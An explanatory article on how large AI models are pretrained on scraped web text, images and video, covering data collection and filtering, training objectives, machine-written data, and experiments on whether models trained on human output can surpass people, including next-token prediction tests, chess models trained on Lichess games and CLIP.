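# What large AI models learn from scraped web text, images and video

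## How models are trained on scraped web data

Large AI models, such as those behind chatbots and image and video generators, start their training on enormous collections of text, pictures and video from the public web. Programs gather this web-scraped data automatically, and the people who made it did not intend it for training AI. Some of it is casual data, which people produce for everyday purposes, such as holiday photos, home videos and forum posts. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, a model learns to predict or reconstruct this material and thereby acquires facts and skills that no programmer wrote into it.

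Theorists dispute whether a model trained to predict what ordinary people write, photograph and film can become better than people at anything. The question matters for AI safety because developers may not have planned or tested for an ability that emerges from bulk data. Individual cases are easier to judge, but only with some knowledge of the training data, what the training task rewards and which people the model competed against.

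### What developers collect

Much of the training text comes from web crawls. A crawler is a program that downloads a page, extracts its links and follows them to further pages. Common Crawl is a foundation that publishes a new crawl almost every month. The archive it released in October 2026 contains 2.16 billion pages, about 371 tebibytes uncompressed. The August crawl took two weeks, reached 40.2 million hosts and included some 0.7 billion addresses that had not appeared in any earlier crawl (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*). Developers combine many such archives with other sources. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a language model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web crawls, code, PDF documents and machine-written text.

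Web pages often store a short description of each image, called alt-text, for readers who cannot see it, and a crawler can save the image and its description together. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, assembled 100 billion image-text pairs from alt-text and page titles, ten times as many as in the largest sets previously reported. The developers of CLIP, an influential image-text model, had built a more selective set. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), they searched the web with roughly 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each, which gave them about 400 million pairs.

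The best-documented video case is Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which used more than a million hours of internet video, nearly all from YouTube. General uploads supplied most of the hours, but tutorials supplied almost a third of the samples the model trained on, so the training footage leaned towards people showing how to do something. Newer collections are larger and documented much less fully. Nvidia's *Cosmos 3* (2026) started from 3 billion raw videos and 7.8 billion raw images, and its report describes the sources only as diverse. Sparse documentation is normal for the field. *VidaForge* (2026), a set of open tools for preparing video data, includes a survey of technical reports which shows that many leading video models have little or no published description of their data processing. People outside the companies therefore mostly don't know how much of a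 commercial video generator's training data is casual footage.

### How they clean it

Raw web pages contain a lot of clutter, such as menus, advertisements and the same press release on hundreds of sites. The developers of JoyAI-LLM Flash used fixed rules to filter out repetitive or low-quality text, removed near-duplicate pages, and then processed the rest with specially trained language models, including one that removed advertisements and navigation bars line by line. Each duplicate left in the data takes up training that could have gone to something new. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives an extreme example, a drop-down menu of month names that occurred 156,000 times in Common Crawl.

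Filtering shrinks image collections far more. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) began with 2.9 billion raw pairs and ended with 103.8 million. Most of the loss came from two crude filters on the two largest sources, which removed images that measured less than 512 pixels on a side or scored low on an automatic rating of visual appeal. Only about 91 million of the 2.8 billion images from those sources remained. Later steps removed unsafe pictures, near-copies, watermarks and images from stock-photo sites. The filter for visual appeal probably removes a larger share of casual photos than of other images, since a blurred snapshot of someone's kitchen will not score well.

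Video needs an extra first step, in which software cuts long recordings into single scenes. Developers then again filter, remove duplicates and add descriptions. Cosmos 3 kept 347.7 million clips.

Cleaning saves computing power but narrows what the data covers. Wang and colleagues found that keeping only well-matched image-text pairs reduces the cultural diversity of the set, even at 100 billion pairs. In the VidaForge experiments, two kinds of video model trained either once on about 580,000 mixed clips or twice on 290,000 selected ones. The mixed pool gave slightly better average results for both (60.6 against 59.7 points on a test of generated video), although the runs were short and the generator could not yet produce coherent video reliably. For text, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) projects that raw Common Crawl would eventually beat every filtered version it tested, though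 this could take up to about 10^30 arithmetic operations. Filtering still helps when less computing power is available, but the discarded data evidently contains something that models can use.

### What the data records and what it leaves out

Web-scraped data is rich in what people choose to post and what their cameras capture by accident. A family photo may also show wall sockets, road markings and plants in the background. Captions add names and places, and the survey *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes that alt-text often includes locations, dates and the names of celebrities. This breadth is the most obvious advantage a model could have over a human expert, since no person has looked at billions of such pictures.

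The gaps in scraped data are just as systematic. People post the answer that worked and rarely the wrong guesses before it, so much of the reasoning behind a text is never written down. Assran and colleagues point out a similar limit in video, which shows a sequence of states without the actions that produced them. A clip of someone opening a jar doesn't record how hard the hand gripped, what the lid felt like or when it began to give. A model may be able to infer some of this from visible effects, but it has no measurements to check the inference against. Private knowledge is also missing, including company files, medical records and the tricks of a trade that workers show each other on the job. Even ordinary conversation is scarce, at only 2.7% of web data according to the data company DatologyAI's *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025).

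### Three training tasks

The task for text is next-token prediction. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses the sentence about the quick brown fox as an example: given "The quick brown fox" and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the model should give its highest probability to "jumps". A formula called the cross-entropy loss, which *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) sets out, measures how far off it was:

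L = −Σ p(i) log q(i)

Here q(i) is the model's probability for token i, and p(i) is the true distribution. The real sentence continues with "jumps", so p is 1 for that token and 0 for all the others, and the sum reduces to −log q("jumps"). A model that spreads its probability evenly over the 32,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.4 (with natural logarithms). If it gives "jumps" a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39, and if it gives 0.9, the loss is 0.11. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's weights, which are its adjustable numbers, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this for every token in the collection.

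Suppose a phrase occurs a hundred times in the training data and "jumps" follows it ninety times. A model gets the lowest average loss on those hundred cases by giving "jumps" a probability of 0.9. The title of *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) refers to these observed frequencies. But most long passages occur only once, so the model has no frequencies to copy for them. It lowers its loss on new passages by learning patterns that hold across many texts. For example, a model that can add can easily predict the total at the bottom of an invoice.

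Image-text models commonly learn by matching images with their captions. A small training batch might contain three photos: a dog on a beach ("Rex at Brighton"), a cake ("Ana turns six") and a church ("the view from our hotel"). One network converts each photo into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each caption. Comparing every photo with every caption gives nine combinations, three right and six wrong. Training adjusts both networks so that the numbers become more alike for the right combinations and less alike for the wrong ones. With only three pairs, detecting a dog is enough to tell the first photo from the others. Wang and colleagues used batches of about 32,000 pairs, or around a billion combinations. A batch that large will contain other dogs on other beaches, so it helps if the network also detects that the beach has pebbles. After training, the same comparison can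 sort new pictures zero-shot, meaning from an instruction alone and without training on examples of that task. The user writes several descriptions and the model picks the one closest to the picture.

The remaining task is reconstruction, which comes in two main forms. One, used by V-JEPA 2, is filling in hidden parts of a video. Software divides a clip into small blocks, each two frames long and 16 by 16 pixels across, and removes some of them. If the clip shows a ball that rolls behind a chair and out again, the missing blocks might be the ones where it reappears. An encoder turns the visible blocks into numerical summaries, and a second part of the model predicts the summaries of the hidden blocks. A slowly updated copy of the encoder processes the whole clip to produce the correct summaries, and the loss is the absolute difference between these and the predictions. Because the model predicts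 summaries instead of pixels, it can capture the path of the ball and leave out details such as the position of each blade of grass.

Cosmos 3 learns to generate images and video by removing noise. For example, a pixel with a brightness of 0.8, mixed half and half with a random value of 0.2, becomes 0.5. The model receives the 0.5 and should output 0.6, the change from the random value to the true one. With only one pixel it would have to guess, but it also receives the rest of the noisy clip and a text description, which narrow down what the scene can be. Cosmos 3 works on compressed codes for the video instead of raw pixels, but the arithmetic is the same. To produce a new video, the model starts from pure noise and applies its predicted changes in many small steps. Developers can also leave the first frames clean during training and add noise only to the later ones. The model then has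 to predict how the scene continues, which makes this task a natural place to look for any knowledge of physics.

### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining produces a base model. A base model for text continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards. It often begins with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as example answers. For text, this usually means the same next-token task as before. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces attempts, and training adjusts it towards those that score well. The score can come from a program that checks a calculation or runs a piece of code, and the model can then find solutions that no human example contains. A superhuman result after heavy reinforcement learning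 is therefore weak evidence about what web data can teach.

The boundary between pretraining and post-training has become less clear. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers mixed instruction-and-answer data into the later stages of pretraining. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) likewise lists machine-generated examples formatted like fine-tuning data among its categories of pretraining data. A 2026 base model may therefore have been trained on many examples of answered questions before post-training starts.

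### Machine-written text in the training data

Other models have written or rewritten a large share of recent pretraining text, so "trained on the web" is now only partly true. One reason is that human-written text is running short relative to computing power. The most common method is to rephrase existing pages. In one example from *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026), a sentence on the history of the Delphi method, a US military technique from the 1950s and 1960s, becomes a question about the method's origin with a short answer.

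DatologyAI's version of this is BeyondWeb (2025), which turns selected web pages into question-and-answer pairs, more instructive prose and denser summaries. A model with 8 billion weights, trained on 180 billion tokens, averaged 63.7% over 14 tests with BeyondWeb in its data, 7.1 percentage points more than with RedPajama, a lightly cleaned web collection. It matched the final RedPajama result after 23.2 billion tokens. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, since BeyondWeb starts from better pages than RedPajama does. The advantage over Nemotron-Synth, a rival set of rephrased high-quality pages, was 2.6 points. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in these results. A smaller experiment in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gave an existing model 10 billion tokens of extra training on real pages, on machine-made rephrasings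 or on a mixture, and found practically no difference, with average scores of 44.0%, 44.1% and 43.9%. Because the rephrasings were added only late in training, this does not rule out a larger effect over a full pretraining run.

Developers use the technique at scale, whatever its exact benefit. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens from a mix of 20 trillion. DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of machine-written text for the model, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. The report does not give the amount of machine-written text used in training, but if all of it went into the mix, it would make up about two fifths of the tokens there.

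Rephrased text still gets most of its information from people, but a machine chooses the wording and what to include. The same is true of rewritten image captions. Aubin and colleagues used four different models to write new captions for MONET. A rewritten caption can lose what made the original valuable. For example, "Rex at Brighton" may become "a brown dog standing on a pebble beach". It can also add knowledge that the captioning model got elsewhere. Both effects make it harder to trace an ability back to casual data.

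### How to judge a comparison with humans

The claim that a model "beats humans" can be trivial or extraordinary, depending on which humans it is compared with. A model is better than most people if it outperforms typical participants who have no special training. It is at expert level if it does about as well as people who practise the task seriously. The word "superhuman" is best kept for a model that outperforms the best human specialists at the same task under comparable conditions.

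A score can show how a model compares with humans only if both do the same task under the same conditions. The tasks differ if the model chooses among five answers and the human has to come up with one. The conditions include time, tools, image quality, the number of attempts and the chance to practise.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, inflates scores. Wang and colleagues removed images that also appeared in any of more than 90 common tests, and Assran and colleagues excluded the videos in their target tests from the pool from which they selected YouTube scenes. Text is harder to protect, because a search for exact copies can miss a rephrased test question.

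The last check is whether the ability comes from pretraining or later training. The cleanest evidence comes from training runs that differ only in their pretraining data. Wang and colleagues trained one model on a single pass over 100 billion distinct image-text pairs and an identical model on ten passes over 10 billion, using the same computing power. On a test of locating household photos from around the world, the first model scored 41.7% and the second 35.9%. This is quite convincing evidence that the gain came from the wider range of web data. However, the comparison didn't include humans, so it doesn't show how well the models perform relative to people.

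Such paired runs are expensive, and for reasoning models researchers often rely on a cheaper measure, pass@k: the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@50 of about 92%. If post-training raises its pass@1 to 90%, it has mainly made the model more reliable at finding a solution it could already reach. The same can't be concluded about a problem that the base model fails in all of a thousand attempts and solves after post-training. When answers are short, results at large values of k should be interpreted with care, because a model given enough attempts will sometimes reach the right answer by luck.

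## Whether a model trained on human output can exceed humans

Pretraining rewards a model for matching its data, most of which people wrote, photographed or filmed. A model trained this way isn't necessarily limited to the ability of the ablest of those people, as a few simple examples demonstrate. Many people nevertheless conclude that it could at best write like the smartest author on the web. The newsletter essay *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* describes this as a common argument and sets out to refute it. How far a real model can exceed its sources is a harder question, and small controlled experiments have done more to answer it than the theoretical debate.

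### Why prediction can be harder than writing

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety theorist Yudkowsky (2023) asked whether predicting all internet text takes more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of it had. (GPTs are language models of the kind behind ChatGPT.) One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes, such as "2021, 43, 47". The person who writes the list picks 43 and 47 and multiplies them, but a model that reads from left to right sees 2021 first and has to factor it to predict 43.

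Recovering two small primes from their product is easy. If the primes have several hundred digits, a computer can still multiply them in an instant, but no publicly known method lets ordinary computers recover them in a practical amount of time. If each digit counts as one token, a model that can only guess at a 300-digit prime has a cross-entropy loss of about 2.3 per digit, or about 690 in total. A model that could factor the product would have a total loss of about 0.7, since it would be unsure only about which prime comes first. Training therefore keeps rewarding improvement long after the model has matched the author of the list. Yudkowsky used the example to show that a predictor may need more ability than the process it predicts, though he did not expect GPTs to factor large numbers.

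Ordinary text can be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports findings that the scientists did not know until they ran the experiment, but a model has to assign probabilities to those findings before seeing them. A writer can spend an hour on a verse that the model must predict with a small, fixed amount of computation per token. Writing that 7 × 8 is 54 takes no talent, but to give "54" a sensible probability, a model has to account for both the right answer and the ways people miss it.

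"Human output" is a rather loose description of web-scraped data, because some of it comes from processes that are not human. The essay *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* gives the example of games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. Even if people posted the games, the program chose the moves, and a model could reach the lowest loss on them only by learning to play at Stockfish's level. Comments on the essay give records of share prices as another example. The same point applies to accidental background detail in photographs.

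### How much a hard task says about the model

Several people who replied to Yudkowsky accept that the difficulty of prediction isn't capped at human ability, but deny that we can infer much about real systems from this. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that part of what human brains do is predict their sensory input. Doing this perfectly would require understanding everything observable in the universe, which people obviously don't. Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and we can't judge how clever they are from the impossibility of the task. Kulveit argues that what a system learns depends on its data, its design and how it can best use limited resources.

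Kulveit distinguishes systematic human mistakes from random ones. The way to predict a systematic mistake with the least computation is often to follow the same faulty steps as the person, which makes the model more like a human at that point. Random mistakes take too much computation to predict, so a model with limited resources will assign them a rough probability and use its computation elsewhere.

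Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made a similar point with a modified game of rock-paper-scissors in which the player sees the opponent's move in encrypted form before choosing. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which in some sense makes the game harder than proving a famous theorem. Yet a player who ignores the encrypted message and picks at random still wins a third of the time, and it would be absurd to call that player good at an extremely hard game. Similarly, a language model can have a fairly low loss on web text while failing on every line of the list of primes.

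Christiano also asked whether a model does its best thinking internally, while working out what a person would write, or by writing out the steps a person would take, which can't be determined from the model's loss. Suppose a user wants to know how a news story will end. The user can ask the model for the outcome directly, or have it write out a person's step-by-step reasoning about the story. If the second method gives better answers, then a good part of the model's ability comes from useful steps copied from human writers. In 2023 Christiano expected this copying to be the most useful way to apply models to most economically relevant tasks, though he agreed with Yudkowsky that a model would become much smarter than people in the limit.

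Yudkowsky's critics and defenders were partly arguing about different claims. A later review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* separates two of them. The reviewer accepts that human ability is not enough to solve the prediction task, but rejects the claim that the task is harder than "the task of being a human", because people too can always do better at their own goals. Only the first claim is needed to refute the idea that training on human output limits a model to human ability. The reviewer also remarked that the question had become academic by 2024, because developers no longer relied on predicting human text alone. That is true of current systems, but the question still matters for deciding whether a particular ability could have come from web data or must have come from later training.

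### What a perfect predictor would write

The "simulator" view of language models goes further than Yudkowsky's claim. On this view, a model learns general rules for how situations unfold in text and can apply them to situations that nobody has described. What it can learn would then be limited by the structure of the world that all the texts together imply, not by the skill of the best author. For example, if a thousand travellers each post the departure and arrival times of one train journey, their posts together may contain most of the timetable, even though none of them knows it. A model that had pieced the timetable together could describe a connection that no traveller ever made.

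The opposing argument concerns what a model would write even if it predicted web text perfectly. Given the words "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is", such a model would assign the highest probabilities to a remark about ongoing research, a sales pitch or a false hope, because sentences that start this way on the web usually continue like that. Better prediction makes a model's output more like web text, but past some point it no longer makes the output more accurate. This example involves three separate difficulties, some more serious than others.

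The web may lack the relevant data. If no text on the web displays a certain level of ability, training a model to match the web more closely does not train it to reach that level. If a model exceeded that level by accident, more scale could even remove the extra ability, much as children say "goed" while applying the general rule and stop once they learn the exceptions. But this argument has to be made separately for each ability. The web has no pages by superintelligent authors, but it does have games between chess engines, experimental results and holiday photos whose captions name the place. Where the data records a correct outcome, a model can learn to predict that outcome better than the person who typed it in.

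Another difficulty is that a model may have knowledge that prompts don't bring out. Suppose training on thousands of medical papers had somehow given a model the information needed for a cure. It would still complete a sentence about the cure with a remark about ongoing research, because that is how such sentences usually end. A prompt could present the text as a medical textbook from 2050, but most web texts that open that way are fiction or discussions about prompting, so the model would predict more text of that kind. A prompt specific enough to bring out the cure might have to contain much of it. Fine-tuning on questions and answers makes the model predict a helpful answerer instead of a random web author, but the answerer in those examples doesn't know the cure either.

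This argument covers only a model's outputs, so the model may still contain knowledge that it doesn't show. Researchers might find that knowledge by examining the model's internal numbers, and further training could make it appear in the outputs. This is also a safety concern, because a test that relies on prompts may then underestimate what a model can do after more training.

The last difficulty is that observation alone often can't identify causes. Suppose thousands of posts mention that people who take a certain vitamin live longer. The vitamin may work, or healthier people may be more likely to buy it. More posts of the same kind would fit both explanations equally well, so even an ideal reasoner would remain unsure. Scientists deal with this by giving the vitamin to a random half of a group, which a model in pretraining cannot do. The web contains reports of many such experiments, so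 the problem is worst for questions that nobody has tested. A larger model helps less with this difficulty than with the other two.

Both sides' arguments therefore depend on the data more than their general statements suggest. The simulator view is right that texts can together contain knowledge that no single author had, as in the timetable example. It is much less clear how often a model extracts such knowledge, and how often it will state it when asked.

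### People and models at the same prediction task

Humans and models can be compared directly at least on the training task, predicting the next token. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of 60 people, drawn from a Facebook group and the staff and advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. Each participant saw a random piece of web text and guessed the next token, then learned the right answer and guessed the one after it. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, scored 56% on the same data. A model with only 125 million weights did better than every participant.

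Practice made little difference. Seven people guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took around five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%. Pooling people's guesses may not help much either. Shlegeris and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, in which 50 people together predicted 28% of a podcast transcript, while the older model GPT-2 predicted 36%.

The comparison is unfair to people because tokens are often fragments of words, which people have no experience of guessing. When the researchers counted only whole words, about 62% of the tokens, the gap shrank considerably. They could not tell how much of this came from removing the unfair difficulty and how much from removing rare names, which models predict better than people do. Contamination is less of a concern, because the smaller models scored almost the same on text from their training set as on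 held-out text.

Guessing the likeliest token is also not quite what models train for, since the loss depends on the probabilities they assign. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so a second experiment used an indirect method. It showed 54 participants a passage and two candidate tokens, one real and one that GPT-2 had produced, and asked how likely the first was compared with the second. A person's probability for the real token y then follows from the formula

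h(y) = 1 / Σ r(x, y)

where r(x, y) is how likely the person considers token x relative to y, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If there were only three tokens, and someone considered the other two half as likely and a quarter as likely as the real one, the result would be 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57%. To avoid asking 50,000 questions per passage, the researchers asked about a small sample of plausible tokens and weighted the answers to make up for the rest.

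People again did worse than the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 117 million weights. This result is less reliable than the first because it is based on only 120 passages, some participants found the scoring confusing, and people are bad at expressing their uncertainty in percentages. However, the small samples make every loss look lower than it really is, which favours the participants.

It is unclear whether this counts as superhuman, because nobody practises next-token prediction as a profession and there are no specialists to compare with the models. The researchers allow that some people might, with enough practice, beat medium-sized models (up to about 1.3 billion weights), but they consider it very unlikely that even the best humans could beat substantially larger ones. The more important limitation is that the skill is narrow. GPT-2 predicted text better than people but wrote far less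 coherently. A predictor has to weigh all the plausible continuations, including the names and spelling habits that might come next, while a writer needs only one good continuation. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the result may reflect the greater amount of general knowledge that models store, and that a good predictor can still be a poor planner. The experiment does show that a model trained on human text can beat people at something, but to get evidence about skills that people value, researchers need a task with a clear measure of success.

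### Chess models that beat their teachers

Chess has such a measure, because rating systems turn wins and losses into a number. The debate had already turned to chess when a writer using the name titotal replied to Yudkowsky, predicting that a model trained only on human games would learn to play human chess and would lose badly to Stockfish. Tom Shlomi answered that the order of the text matters. If each game's record gives the winner before the moves, a user can start a record with "White wins" and have the model continue it, which favours winning moves over typical ones.

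In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the basic question without that device. They trained models with 50 million weights on games drawn from about a billion played in 2023 on Lichess, a free chess site. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. Each game was a string of characters in standard chess notation, and the training task was to predict the next character. The models were not given the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. When playing, a model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

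To measure the models' strength, the researchers had each one play 300 games against Stockfish at three reduced levels. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500, higher than any of the players they learned from. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from.

All of this depended on a setting called sampling temperature. A language model outputs a probability for each possible continuation, and software then picks one. At temperature 1, it picks at random according to the model's probabilities. A lower temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If four moves have probabilities of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, the first rises to 57% at a temperature of 0.5 and to 99.7% at 0.1. Close to zero, the software almost always picks the most likely move.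 The two successful chess models reached a rating of 1500 at a temperature of 0.001.

At temperature 1, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues proved that a model of this kind cannot beat its best source. Suppose that k players contribute equally to every position. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the average of the players' own:

f(move) = (1/k) × [f₁(move) + f₂(move) + … + fₖ(move)]

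A model that samples from this average behaves like someone who picks one of the players at random before each move. Its expected score in any position is therefore the average of the players' scores there, which can't be higher than the best player's score. If three players choose well 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, the model chooses well 40% of the time.

Choosing the likeliest move changes the outcome, because it discards every move except the one with the highest average probability across players. If three players each find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise each make a different blunder, the best move averages 40% and each blunder 20%, so a model that chooses the likeliest move always plays the best one.

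| | Best move | Ann's blunder | Ben's blunder | Cleo's blunder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40% | 60% | – | – |
| Ben | 40% | – | 60% | – |
| Cleo | 40% | – | – | 60% |
| Model (average) | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Sampling from the model gives the best move 40% of the time, as often as each player finds it. Always choosing the model's most likely move gives the best move every time. This improvement comes entirely from pooling the players' moves. A model trained only on Ann's moves would repeat her usual blunder in every game if it always chose the most likely move.

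Now suppose that all three players make the same blunder. The average gives 60% to the blunder and 40% to the best move, so a model that takes the most likely move is always wrong and does worse than any of the players. Low temperature amplifies whatever is most common in the data, and shared errors are often very common.

Zhang and colleagues also proved, more generally, that a single player is enough if the mistakes are purely random. For example, if a player moves at random 90% of the time and perfectly otherwise, in positions with 30 legal moves and one best move, the best move has a probability of 13% and every other move 3%. The most likely move is therefore always correct. They also proved that several players are enough if each plays perfectly in some kinds of position and at random in the rest. If one specializes in openings and the other in endgames, averaging their move probabilities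 in an endgame, again with 30 legal moves, gives the best move about 52% and each alternative less than 2%.

The actual games fit this account fairly well. In 100 games by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning averaged 37.8% with ordinary sampling and 40.0% at the lowest temperature. The gains were large in a few positions and almost zero in most, as one would expect if the main benefit is avoiding the occasional blunder. The model's choice matched Stockfish's top move 22.6% of the time with ordinary sampling and 29.6% at the lowest temperature.

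The researchers suggest that the third model failed because its sources were too much alike. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, the players rated up to 1500 varied less in their moves than the weaker groups did. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes random slips, while players rated 1500 may share mistaken ideas. This is plausible, but the measurement misses most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. The experiment also does not rule out the simpler explanation that such a small model cannot play much better than 1500 without seeing a board.

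The result is impressive given the models' sources, but Lichess starts new players at 1500, so all three models remained far below strong human players, let alone Stockfish. Titotal's prediction holds in that sense. Zhang and colleagues write that denoising offers no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't devise. It makes a model reliably as good as its sources are at their best moments. That may be very useful in a field where experts know what to do and often make mistakes, but it doesn't help where nobody knows what to do.

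### Three routes beyond the source

Averaging away errors is only one way a model can surpass the people behind its data. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three routes: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. They tested all three with simulated experts. They took a network of real-world facts and replaced the names with fictional ones, so that no model could know the answers from earlier training. Each expert knew some of the facts, held false beliefs about others, and wrote simple sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y". The researchers trained language models on these sentences and counted how many true facts the models could complete.

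The chess models surpassed the players they learned from by denoising. In the denoising experiment, every expert knew the same share of the facts and had independent false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who were each right only 20% of the time, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at a temperature of zero. As with the three chess players, the right answer is the most common one, because about 20 experts name a country's true capital and the other 80 scatter their answers over many wrong cities. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts.

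Denoising requires independent errors, and the errors in web text often are not independent. Thousands of people repeat the same popular myth, often because they copied it from each other. More data of this kind makes a model more confident in the myth.

Selection can succeed even where most people share a mistake, provided that the people who know a subject write about it more than others do. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 30% of cryptography questions, and a cryptographer has the opposite record. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. If each writes half the answers in both fields, the average of their answers also scores 60%. But if the lawyer writes 80% of the legal answers and the cryptographer writes 80% of the cryptography answers, the average scores 78% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3). This is higher than either expert's score, even without lowering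 the temperature. The result doesn't contradict the proof of Zhang and colleagues, which assumes that all sources contribute equally to every question.

Abreu and colleagues state the general condition for two experts a and b as follows, where r is an expert's expected score on a question x and g is the share of the data on that question that comes from the expert:

E[(rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) × (gₐ(x) − g_b(x))] > 0

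On average over the test questions, the better expert must also write more often. In the example, the lawyer has an advantage of 0.6 on legal questions and a share of the writing that is also 0.6 higher. The product is 0.36, as it is for cryptography.

The researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert knowledge of as little as 1% of the total. A setting between 0 and 1 controlled how closely the experts kept to what they knew. At 1, an expert with 90% accuracy in one area and 5% in another writes down 90% of the facts that come up in the strong area and 5% of those in the weak one. At 0.8, the shares rise to 92% and 24%, so the expert produces almost five times as much unreliable text. With enough experts, the models came close to perfect accuracy, and they did better the more closely the experts kept to their own areas.

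Of the three routes, selection is probably the most relevant to casual data. People tend to post about the town they live in, the car they repair and the illness they have. Working out where a photograph was taken is a natural example of pooling such knowledge, because it draws on pictures from millions of these people. The condition is easy to violate, though. On a controversial topic, the people who post the most may know the least, and the model has no independent measure of who knows more.

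In generalization, a model answers questions that no single source can. Suppose one expert knows that Mira Voss wrote *The Blue Lantern*, and another knows that she was born in Tarn. Neither can say where the book's author was born, but a model that learned from both might. To teach the format, Abreu and colleagues gave a model with a billion weights up to 80,000 examples of such two-step questions where one expert knew both facts. They then tested it on questions that combined facts from different experts.

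The results were much weaker than for the other routes. The model had learned almost all the individual facts but answered only 34% of the combined questions correctly, compared with 20% for a shortcut that relies on which names often occur together. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples in training. More varied wording of the single facts raised accuracy to 37%, while varied wording of the two-step examples had no effect. Preliminary trials suggested that larger models would help only a little.

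When the model wrote out the intermediate step, its accuracy rose above 60%. Once it has written "the author is Mira Voss", it only has to answer where Mira Voss was born, which one of the experts knew. Abreu and colleagues note that this turns generalization back into selection. Writing out the step also partly addresses the problem of knowledge that prompts do not reach, because the model already had both facts but often failed to connect them until it wrote out the link.

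These experiments can isolate each route because they use simple facts and artificial experts, so their percentages are a poor guide to models trained on the real web. The 34% comes from a small model, and the experiment did not test longer chains of reasoning. The requirements on the data do carry over: denoising needs independent errors, selection needs people who mostly write about what they know, and generalization needs many examples of facts being combined. Abreu and colleagues also mention a possibility outside their scheme, which they call skill discovery. If it means finding an ability that no source or combination of sources supplies, it may take something like reinforcement learning, where a model can try solutions that nobody has written down.

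## What image models learn from web pictures and captions

The skill selection that Abreu and colleagues described applies well to captions, since a cat breeder names the breed in the photo and a birdwatcher names the bird. CLIP, a model trained on about 400 million image-text pairs, was an early demonstration of how much a model can learn from such captions.

### Recognizing things by their captions

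In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) first tried to train a model to write each photo's caption word for word. This is hard because people might post the same photo with a description, a joke or a comment on the weather. A simpler model that predicted only which words occur in the caption, in any order, learned to recognize objects three times faster. Training the model to match photos to captions instead was another four times more efficient.

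The main test was ImageNet, a collection of photos sorted into 1,000 categories. Most earlier models had trained on its 1.28 million labelled examples, but CLIP used none of them. It chose among captions such as "A photo of a goldfish" and was right 76.2% of the time, about as often as ResNet-50, a well-known model that had trained on the labels. An earlier attempt without labels had reached 11.5%. Wording also mattered, since ImageNet includes both construction cranes and the birds, and the word "crane" alone fits either. Replacing single words with full sentences, and averaging over 80 versions of them, raised accuracy by almost 5 points with no further training, so a test with badly chosen captions would have understated what the model had learned.

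Radford and colleagues also compared CLIP with people. Five participants looked at 3,669 photos of cats and dogs and chose among 37 breeds, without example photos or an internet search. They averaged 53.7%, and CLIP scored 93.5%. CLIP is therefore better than most people at the task, but the result doesn't show that it is superhuman, because the participants were not breeders or vets. Much of the gap was probably because they didn't know which name went with which breed. After seeing one sample photo of each breed, people averaged 75.7%, and nearly all of the improvement came on pictures they had been unsure about. CLIP learned far less efficiently. Its training processed 12.8 billion images, counting repeats, which would take 405 years to view at one per second.

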